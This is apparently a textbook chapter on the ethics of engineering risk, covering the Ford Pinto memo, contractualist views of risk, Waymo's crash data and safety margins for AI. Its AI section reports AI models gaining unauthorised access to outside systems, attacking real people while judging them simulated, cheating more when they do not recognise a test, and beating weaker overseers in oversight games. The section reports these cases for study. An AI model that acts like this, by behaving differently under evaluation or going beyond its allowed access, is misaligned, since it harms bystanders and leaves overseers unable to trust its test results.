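Viscusi (2015) explains in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that Ford wrote the memo associated with the Pinto case because NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was considering a new rule. The memo's heading refers to a rollover test, not to rear-end collisions, and it covered 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks at a time when Ford was making about half a million Pintos a year. According to the legal blog Overlawyered, Gary Schwartz, a law professor who re-examined the case in 1991, found that the memo concerned American cars in general and did not consider what Ford might have to pay victims. The common account, in which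 Ford worked out that paying damages to burned Pinto drivers would be cheaper than fixing the tank, therefore misdescribes the memo.

The Pinto's safety record was also more ordinary than its reputation suggests. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports figures Schwartz collected, which show 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos a year, compared with 7.3 per million for small cars generally. The Pinto's death rate in rear-end collisions with fire was about 22 per cent higher than other small cars', though Schwartz warned that this comparison was hard to interpret. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, argue that nobody at Ford made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car, and that the Pinto resulted from the routine work of separate departments.

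Other evidence still counts against Ford. Viscusi quotes a different internal memo, which recommended deferring safety measures until 1976 to save $20.9 million in design costs. It comes from a lawsuit over a woman's death in a burning Ford Mustang II. This recommendation is much closer to what people believe the Pinto memo contained.

A consequentialist can also condemn the arithmetic in Ford's memo. Viscusi says that Ford took its figure of $200,000 per death from typical court awards, though other accounts trace it to an estimate by NHTSA. Court awards mainly replace lost income, and Viscusi puts the value of a statistical life at roughly ten times lost earnings. At ten times Ford's figure, or $2 million per death, the benefits in the table come to about $374 million, and the change was well worth making. It would have been worth making at any value above about $690,000 per death. Viscusi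 makes a similar calculation for the faulty ignition switches that General Motors (GM) recalled in 2014. Thirteen deaths at $9.1 million each come to $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall.

The deeper complaint is that a total doesn't show who faces the danger and who gains, and a better price for a life doesn't fix that. Suppose all ten expected deaths would fall on 100 people who live under the bridge, each with a 1 in 10 chance of dying. The second path would still save nine lives at $11 million each. An analyst who values a life at $9.1 million would leave it out, and the residents would bear that risk so that a million drivers could save $100 each.

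The consequentialist can reply that the people the money would save elsewhere are individuals too, and are easy to forget because nobody can identify them. Viscusi quotes the judge Frank Easterbrook on a case in which a passenger was hurt when someone pressed an escalator's stop button. Easterbrook wrote that the injured person appears in court as "a person, not a probability". The people the button protects don't appear in court at all. This is a good reply to anyone who would spend without limit on the victims they can see, but a much weaker one to the residents, who are being asked to risk their lives to lower other people's tolls.

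### A right not to be put at risk

Hansson holds that everyone has a claim not to be exposed to risk by others. If that claim were absolute, it would forbid driving, building and cooking with gas, since all of them endanger somebody. He therefore allows exposure only if it is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage, a condition van de Poel quotes from a 2003 paper.

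Driving can meet this condition, because drivers endanger one another and all of them gain from being able to drive. The bridge's users are in much the same position, but the residents underneath are not unless they gain from a wider arrangement, for instance by crossing bridges that other people live under. If a city put its single-path bridges over poor districts and its stronger ones everywhere else, the poor could object even if that layout minimized expected deaths.

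The difficulty is that what counts as an "advantage" depends on the alternative. If the alternative is no bridge, even a bridge with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death might benefit someone who would otherwise drive an extra hour every day, so this comparison would permit almost any bridge. If the alternative is a bridge with two load paths, the answer depends on whether $100 is worth more to the user than avoiding a risk of 9 in a million, which is the same calculation a consequentialist would make.

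But Hansson requires the benefits to outweigh the risks for each person, and his fairness condition limits how the two can be compared. If the owner leaves out the steel and keeps the $100 million instead of lowering the tolls, the users bear the extra risk and get nothing in return. They have a complaint whatever value the analyst puts on a life. To apply Hansson's condition, an engineer has to find out who is exposed, who keeps the savings, and whether they are the same people, though the answers don't produce a number.

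### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists ask whether a principle can be justified to everyone it affects. They compare people's objections one at a time rather than adding them up, so a million people who each lose $100 do not outweigh one person who dies. Risk makes this comparison harder, because a user can object either to the chance of being killed or to actually being killed.

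*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the first approach, ex ante ("beforehand") contractualism, which is based on each person's prospects when the decision is made. At $14.2 million per life, the second path gives every user of the bridge a benefit worth $128 for $100, so the owner should build it. If it cost each user $500, every user would do better without it. When all users face the same risk and pay the same amount, this view gives the same answers as adding up costs and benefits.

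The two give different answers when risks are unequal. Suppose the owner could instead spend the $100 million on equipment that protects 100 maintenance workers, each of whom would otherwise have a 1 in 50 chance of being killed. That would save two lives instead of nine. But it would reduce each worker's risk by 1 in 50, while the other option would reduce each user's by only 9 in a million, so a worker has a far stronger claim than any single user. Conflicts between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk are known as Geoffrey Rose's prevention paradox. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that ex ante contractualism matches common intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not in all, and concludes that it may supply only part of an ethics of risk.

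Under ex post ("afterwards") contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon originally defended, whether a risk is justified depends on what will actually happen to people. This gives a different answer when someone is certain to die but nobody knows who. For example, a fault in the bridge might be certain to kill exactly one of its million users, and repairing it might cost $100 per user.

| | Victim unknown | Victim known |
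|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 1 in a million for everyone | Certain death for one, none for the rest |
| Ex ante | Do not repair, since removing the risk is worth about $14 to each user | Repair |
| Ex post | Repair, since a death outweighs any one person's $100 | Repair |

The top row shows what is wrong with the ex ante view. One person dies in both columns, and the only difference is whether anyone knows who it will be. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that the view makes this irrelevant information morally significant and permits objectionable rules. Suppose a town agrees to draw lots and perform a fatal medical experiment on the loser, because the results will save many others. Before the draw, the rule raises everyone's chance of survival, so everyone seems to have reason to accept it. After the draw, however, doctors must kill a particular person who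 is begging them to stop.

Frick answers that a procedure is justified only if every action in it can be justified to each person at the time someone carries it out. The experiment fails this test at the last step, but the bridge can pass because building it with one load path never requires anyone to harm a known person later. Frick also accepts that contractualism isn't the whole of morality, so the number of deaths can still count as a separate reason to make the repair.

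Testing each step also means that engineers have to justify a risk again when they learn more, even if it was acceptable at the design stage. After the concrete cracked in the bridge at Florida International University, the people waiting at the red light under it faced more than the small risk that the design was supposed to involve, and nobody could have justified keeping the road open to them.

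The ex post view avoids the trouble over names but seems to demand far too much. If a death always outweighs any one person's money, the owner must make the repair even at $10,000 per user, or $10 billion to save one life. The view also seems to rule out a postal service, since one with enough vans will eventually kill someone, and nobody's letters matter as much as that person's life. Its defenders can reply that abandoning such activities also kills people, such as a patient whose medicine arrives late, so there is a death on both sides. That reply works for the post and for $10 billion taken from hospitals, but not when the cost is a small loss spread over people who can easily afford it. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they live under, which may make the view less demanding, but an engineer would still need to know how much weight to give each.

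Real bridge collapses raise another problem for the ex post view because they kill many people at once. If a collapse would kill 50 people, ten expected deaths mean a 1 in 5 chance of a collapse, so probably nobody will die. If the ten expected deaths came instead from pieces of concrete falling on users one at a time, the chance that nobody would die would be about 1 in 22,000. Each user's risk is the same in both cases, but an ex post contractualist has to explain whether the falling concrete is worse because it is almost certain to kill someone.

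The ex ante view is more useful for decisions made at the design stage, because an engineer can use it to explain a decision to every user in terms of that user's own interests. The ex post view easily explains why the owner should compensate the people who are eventually hurt, but the ex ante view has more trouble doing so, since the risk was in those people's interests beforehand.

### Did the users agree?

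A doctor explains a risk to a patient and asks permission before exposing them to it. Van de Poel notes that some writers have proposed the same rule for technology, under which a risk is acceptable if people voluntarily accept it after learning about the risks and benefits. The owner of the bridge might argue that its users have done so, since nobody forces them to cross.

Crossing a bridge is weak evidence of consent to its risks, because it shows at most that someone prefers this bridge to no bridge. Drivers don't know how many load paths a bridge has. The Key Bridge's owner had never calculated the risk of a ship bringing it down, so the owner could not have told drivers what that risk was. Many people have no other practical way to get to work, and children in the back seat do not choose the route. A driver who would pay $100 for a second load path cannot buy one alone.

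Asking everyone properly would not solve the problem, because a million people will not all give the same answer. Some would refuse to pay the extra $100 and others would refuse the higher risk, so the owner would lack somebody's consent whichever design it chose, and could not build the bridge if every user had a veto.

The best reply is to require consent where it is possible and to protect the reasons for it where it is not. An owner can tell maintenance workers what risk they face and let them refuse the job. For the public, consent matters mainly because it gives people some control over what others do to them, and public procedures can supply part of that control:

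- The owner publishes the estimated risk and the assumptions behind it before the design is final.
- Users and the people who live underneath can comment and propose alternatives.
- A public body that doesn't profit from the savings makes the choice and gives its reasons.
- Anyone affected can ask for a review if the traffic, the structure or the estimate changes.

These steps also help satisfy another test on van de Poel's list, which comes from Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022). They hold that imposing a risk must not give anyone arbitrary power over the safe options open to others. An owner who has to publish and reconsider its reasons has less of that power than one who decides in private.

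Procedures cannot fully replace consent. A million drivers can outvote 100 residents at every hearing and still treat them unfairly. A vote therefore needs a limit on what it can decide, such as Hansson's fairness condition or a maximum risk for any one person.

### When nobody can settle the theory

Someone who has to approve a design may find merit in all these views. One popular proposal is to estimate how likely each moral theory is to be right, score every option under each theory, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Van de Poel applies this to an imaginary official deciding whether to impose a lockdown in a pandemic. The official gives utilitarianism a weight of 0.3, a theory of social justice 0.5 and libertarianism 0.2. With the scores van de Poel assigns, a full lockdown gets 31 points, and a partial lockdown and no lockdown get 26 each.

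The result depends on the scale of the scores. If the official doubles the libertarian scores, the option of no lockdown wins with 38 points. Nobody knows how many utilitarian points a libertarian point is worth. Van de Poel also objects that a weighted total gives the public no moral reason for the decision. He prefers deliberation, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Deliberation is slower and may not produce agreement, but a resident under the bridge would get a reason based on fairness or cost instead of a score.

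Engineers have to supply much of what such a deliberation needs. Rae, Megone and colleagues (2015), in *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety*, hold that engineers of safety-critical systems have a duty to identify ethical concerns about risk decisions, analyse them and respond effectively. This duty applies from development and assessment through to operation and maintenance. They consider decisions about which risks are acceptable especially hard to make and justify, partly because engineers may have ethical responsibilities that their contracts don't cover. Their case studies cover safety advice, trade-offs between safety and cost, new technologies, and institutional support for engineers.

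The review of the Florida bridge shows how a contract can fall short in this way. Regardless of the fee, the people driving under the bridge depended on the connections that Louis Berger's engineer had left out of the review. On this account of their duties, the reviewers should at least have told the state about the omission.

Rae (2014), who later co-wrote the paper, called "acceptable" a loaded term in *words you cannot use at GM*, a post to an engineers' mailing list. Rae wanted people to begin by asking to whom something is acceptable, on what information, and by what standard. GM had told its staff to avoid certain words, and Viscusi notes that "defect" was one of them.

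An engineer who recommended a single load path for the bridge could answer Rae's questions in a page. The people affected include residents under the bridge as well as its users. The figure of 1 in 100,000 may assume that the designers made no serious mistake, and doubt about that kind of assumption is Hansson's reason for carrying lifeboats. The recommendation makes economic sense only if preventing a death is worth less than about $11 million. Any of these answers might persuade the owner to pay for the steel.

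Writing these things down lets the owner, the regulator and the public make the final choice with information they could not easily have found for themselves. The engineer does not have to make that choice, which answers the fair objection that engineers have no special authority on moral questions and that nobody elected them to decide how much a life is worth.

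## Safety margins and risk limits for AI

Engineers set margins and limits using some combination of three quantities: the load on a system, the strength that resists it, and the system's failure rate. The reliability index, for example, depends on the difference between strength and load, so both must be in the same unit. Nobody has found a shared unit for load and strength in AI, although some AI failures are easy to count. The table lists the closest equivalents.

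| | Bridge | Driverless car | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Load** | Traffic, wind, its own weight | Miles driven and how difficult they are | Number and length of tasks, and the effort people put into misusing it |
| **Strength** | Load at which a member breaks | Hardest situation it handles safely | How well it keeps to its instructions and how much attack its safeguards withstand |
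| **Failure rate** | Collapses per year | Injury crashes per million miles | Harmful actions per million tasks |

### Driverless cars and human drivers

People usually demand that driverless cars cause less harm than human drivers. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted a version of this standard in 2017 and called it a positive balance of risks. This sets the limit by comparison, so nobody has to decide how many road deaths are acceptable in themselves.

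Waymo publishes the largest set of figures. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with the company's estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its taxis had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). The reduction in injury crashes varies a good deal by type of crash.

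| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

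Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which another driver hit a Waymo taxi from behind. The rows for pedestrians and cyclists also matter morally, because the total could look good even if danger had shifted from passengers to pedestrians, who get nothing from the ride. These figures show no such shift.

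### Which human drivers?

Waymo's comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in those areas, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sceptic could say a machine should have to be safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people without knowing how many miles they drive, which isn't known. It does use a sober, attentive driver as a standard when it tests how its software avoids collisions.

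Both comparisons are reasonable, but for different people. The average driver is the right comparison for a pedestrian, because she shares the street with whoever is driving. A careful driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi should compare it with her own driving. Someone who would otherwise have hired a taxi with a professional driver should compare it with that driver, but no public data give crash rates for human taxi drivers across a range of severities.

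The choice of comparison group probably doesn't reverse the result. Sober and attentive drivers would have to crash at less than a fifth of the average rate to match Waymo's record on injury crashes. Vehicle age also explains little of the difference. Waymo describes an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its taxis had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles generally and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models.

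Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The comparison leaves out freeways, doesn't adjust for the time of day, and comes from cities with little snow. The 82 per cent figure therefore can't be assumed to hold on freeways or in snow.

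### Too few deaths to count

Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its taxis haven't driven far enough. If human drivers in the same places had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, they would have about 2.7 over the distance Waymo has driven. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would, by chance, have no fatal crashes about 7 per cent of the time, and one or none about 25 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its taxis were safer than those drivers, Waymo would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 474 million with one.

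The fall in serious crashes suggests that deaths have fallen too, but it would be a poor guide to deaths if driverless cars killed people in ways that human drivers rarely do. In October 2023 a driverless car from another company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Because these simulations test how the software handles human mistakes, they can't reveal new kinds of mistake that the software might make.

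Waymo's crash record also comes from past versions of its software. Waymo pools miles from many versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. An update can also change every car in the fleet at once. Waymo therefore doesn't use its crash record to decide whether a new version is safe enough. For that it relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

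Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that releasing driverless cars only marginally safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Some people would wait for stronger evidence before allowing more of these cars. By Waymo's figures, waiting until the death rate is statistically certain would cause many serious injuries.

### Capability thresholds

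A general-purpose model has no unit of use comparable to the mile. The same model may correct a poem for one user and run a company's servers for another, and the disasters that most worry its developers haven't happened. Developers have therefore mostly set limits on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold the model back.

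OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines two levels of model capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI says such a model must have adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new biological and chemical weapons.

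A load test shows the minimum a beam can hold, which is what an engineer needs to know. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities likewise shows the minimum it can do, but its developer needs to know the maximum. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model succeeded on some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities; that would have required harder tasks.

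Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, included a margin similar to an engineer's safety factor. The company planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the amount of computation in training adjusted for better methods. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Effective compute could then grow fourfold between tests without the model becoming dangerous unnoticed. This works only if ability grows fairly smoothly with computation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

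The European Union has written the idea of a margin into its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, or justify other criteria. They must then apply a safety margin that allows for three things:

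- the risk may grow after the assessment, for example because someone finds a way to make the model more capable
- the assessment may have missed some of what the model can do
- the safeguards may work less well than expected, because people get round them or switch them off

These resemble the first three items on the structural engineers' list of what a safety factor should cover: unexpected load, weaker material and imperfect theory. But the code sets no number or unit for the margin, so a developer could comply by keeping a large margin or by explaining in a sentence why a small one is enough.

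People can disagree about whether a model has crossed even a carefully written threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Developers can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic's August report did for both AI research and weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism that the third version of the company's scaling policy gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable when the science changes every few months, but a limit protects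 people less if the company that has to meet it can rewrite it.

### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Some researchers want numerical limits on AI risk, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues propose that developers calculate the probability of losing control of a very advanced AI. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly accepted a chance of up to about three in a million that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

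The researchers tried to measure part of this probability with games between a weaker model acting as overseer and a stronger one trying to defeat it. When the stronger player was 400 rating points ahead, a gap at which a chess player would expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scored, the overseer succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in debates and only 9 to 14 per cent in the other three games. Even in debates, its failure rate was more than 100,000 times Compton's limit. But the games are very different from real oversight, and the result depends on how well ratings in a game predict behaviour outside it. The result is better evidence of how far current methods are from such a limit than of the actual risk.

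Limits on individual risk would also be a strange fit for AI. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be at HSE's limit for the public, but expected deaths would exceed 800,000 a year.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues propose a more modest method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors trace the paths by which a system could cause harm, place each path in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and write down their evidence and assumptions. The method uses bands because nobody can tell a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 1,500. Most of the judgements still come from experts rather than from counts of past failures.

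Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, doubt that probabilistic assessment is practical for systems built on language models. It calculates total risk by multiplying the yearly frequency f of each harmful event by its consequence c and adding the results:

R = Σ f × c

To use this formula, an analyst has to list the events and estimate how often each will happen, but new systems keep producing events that nobody listed. Attackers also look for the weakest point and change tactics when a developer fixes it, so the frequency f depends on the defence, unlike the frequency of strong winds at a bridge.

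A measured failure rate can depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought internet access was possible and found three of the cases, or one in 47,000 transcripts. This search missed a batch of transcripts containing the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found only the same four cases, or one in 120 million transcripts.

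The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, mostly because it includes a huge number of sessions in which such a break-in was hardly possible. Waymo's crash rate per mile would similarly fall if it counted miles its taxis travelled on a car transporter. For an agent with internet access and a hacking task, the first rate is much closer to the actual risk.

### Tests that a model can recognise

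Engineers can assume that a bridge's beam will hold as much next year as it did in a load test, apart from wear, because the bridge doesn't behave differently when it is being tested. Developers can't assume this about an AI model, which may behave differently during a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure measures how often the possibility came up, but not how often the model was convinced or what it did differently as a result.

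cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this distinction and criticises Anthropic for reporting little about the second part. Anthropic did use tools that look inside the model to estimate how often its awareness of a test shaped a choice it made. The result was 43 per cent of transcripts in an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

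*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts without the line and 7 per cent with it. The line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). The author did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and later softened the post's title.

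Suppose a model cheats in 7 per cent of the tests it recognises and 34 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real, and recognises 96 per cent of tests. The developer will measure a cheating rate of

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% = 8.1%

The rate in real use will be about four times the measured rate. A developer who knew this could multiply the measurement by four, as an engineer applies a safety factor. But that multiplier depends on two numbers that changed greatly from one version of Fable to the next.

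The error may also go in the opposite direction. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replaying the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model that believes a situation is simulated may therefore behave better because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

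Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. This is sensible, because a model trying to look safe would have no reason to fail a test. The same reasoning suggests that a pass is weaker evidence the more easily the model can recognise the test.

Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed in 2015, detected when they were undergoing an official emissions test and ran cleanly until it was over. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software that did this, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Regulators responded partly by measuring cars on the road, and AI developers likewise monitor their models in real use. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence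 & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### A safety case under review

When no single measurement will do, a developer can still set out its whole argument and let others attack it. Anthropic did this first in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In the August 2026 report, which covers models up to mid-July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Its argument has eight claims:

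1. The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts will probably do little harm.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would be likely to prevent it.
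6. If unnoticed pervasive misalignment did so, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent it.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

The third and sixth claims work like a bridge member and its backup. If a model is pervasively misaligned and nobody has noticed, the company depends on safeguards that it considers only "somewhat likely" to work. Four arguments support the third claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way these models were trained, and alignment tests. A single cause could weaken two of these arguments, just as it could weaken two load paths in a structure. If models can recognise tests, the alignment tests lose some of their value, and so does the good record of earlier models, to the extent that it came from similar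 tests. Anthropic acknowledges, as one of the argument's limitations, that test awareness may be more widespread than it believes, and METR (2026) had raised the same concern about an earlier report in March.

METR published its review of this part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring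 was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

Anthropic and its reviewers reached the same rating, but METR's reason for it is less reassuring because it depends on the current model's limited capability. A bridge that stands because no heavy lorry has crossed it yet is safe today, but its owner should still want to know what will happen when one does. Each new model is likely to be more capable than the last, so the margin METR relied on will shrink unless the safeguards improve. The Key Bridge lost its margin in much the same way, as the ships passing under it got larger while its protection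 stayed the same.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science does not yet support the talk of auditing and verifying. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to prove false. A structural engineer can send the calculations for a joint to a stranger, who can check them for mistakes. A safety case for a model should aim for that standard, but the August report's "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are hard to check even with full access.

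A company's internal standard can still stop a model from being released. Suppose a developer's own alignment tests show that a new model deceives people more often than the company allows, and the company shelves the release at some commercial cost. That failed test would be more informative than a passed one, but the public would have no way to know how close the company's other models came to failing.

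### Margins without probabilities

An engineer might say that this uncertainty is a reason to use safety factors, because builders adopted them long before anyone could calculate the probability of a collapse. Hansson defends them on the same grounds. Gutfraind and Bier apply this reasoning to AI and recommend borrowing from a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that don't need probabilities. A developer could leave a margin around the data it considers safe to train on, run several different filters over a model's outputs, or make a system hand over to a person when something unusual happens. In an earlier project to reduce false statements by an AI system, reviewers judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, but the project didn't test the strategies against attackers.

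The reply is right that margins are still required when probabilities are unknown. But a safety factor has to be applied to a known quantity. An engineer in the 1860s who knew nothing about probability could load steel bars until they broke, and then allow half that load, but nobody can cause a catastrophe to find its limit in the same way. The engineer also has to know which direction is safe. At the Florida bridge, FIGG increased a weight in its calculations to be cautious, which made the joint look stronger than it was. Greater ability may similarly make a model better at both following instructions and evading its monitors, so a higher score on an ability test does not clearly mean a larger margin.

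A margin is easier to define for what developers allow a model to do. When engineers doubt the strength of an old bridge, they often set a weight limit before finding out exactly how much it can hold. Similarly, if tests show that an agent starts to break its rules on tasks longer than eight hours, its developer can limit it to two-hour tasks, a safety factor of 4. This margin still assumes that the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests. A limit that other software enforces doesn't depend on that assumption. For example, a payment service that blocks refunds above £100 will block them even if the agent can detect tests and behaves differently in them.

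## Who is responsible for an engineering design decision

A safety margin protects people only if somebody has the job of setting it, checking it and acting when it runs out. "Responsible" can mean having that job or deserving blame after an accident. Whitbeck calls the job forward-looking because it specifies a goal, such as public safety, and leaves the engineer to work out how to achieve it. Blame concerns something that has already happened. An engineer who does the job badly for a whole career may never be blamed if the weak parts happen to hold.

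### When someone deserves blame

In *The Responsibilities of Engineers*, Van de Poel and Royakkers (2011) give four conditions that usually have to hold before it is fair to blame someone:

- Wrongdoing: the person broke a legal, organisational or moral norm.
- Causal contribution: the harm would not have happened as it did without something the person did or failed to do.
- Foreseeability: the person knew that harm might follow, or could reasonably have found out.
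- Freedom of action: nobody compelled the person to act that way.

People can meet these conditions to different degrees, so blame also comes in degrees. Van de Poel and Royakkers apply the conditions to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching because cold could damage the rubber seals. His managers overruled him and NASA went ahead. The managers and NASA knew of the danger and could have postponed the launch. They were under pressure, but nobody forced them. Boisjoly had done what he could inside the company. He could still have gone to the press, but the likely harm to him and his family reduces any blame for not doing so.

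Foreseeability is the condition for responsibility that engineers can most easily misuse as an excuse. An engineer who skips a calculation doesn't know what it would have shown, but not knowing is part of what the engineer did wrong.

### Taking responsibility in advance

Engineering societies and governments try to settle in advance who must prevent harm. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers begins by requiring members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Many codes also forbid engineers from accepting work beyond their competence. According to Whitbeck, the codes put public safety above other duties, such as keeping a client's secrets.

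A state licensing board can stop an engineer from practising, which is a stronger sanction than expulsion from a professional society. American states require a licensed engineer to stamp the plans for most buildings with a personal seal, which makes that engineer responsible for them. *Professional Engineering*, the rules of the Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers, Professional Land Surveyors, and Professional Landscape Architects, defines the engineer of record as the person who develops the design concept, is in charge, and produces or personally supervises the technical documents. This engineer may delegate part of the design to a specialist, but must give the specialist complete written requirements, review the result and confirm in writing that it meets them. The specialist also seals that part.

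An engineer can seal plans without having drawn every line. In *Bruce F. Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*, an engineer reviewed and changed an architect's plans before sealing them. Because he had taken full responsibility for what the plans contained, the Supreme Court of Missouri reversed a decision that had exposed him to discipline.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

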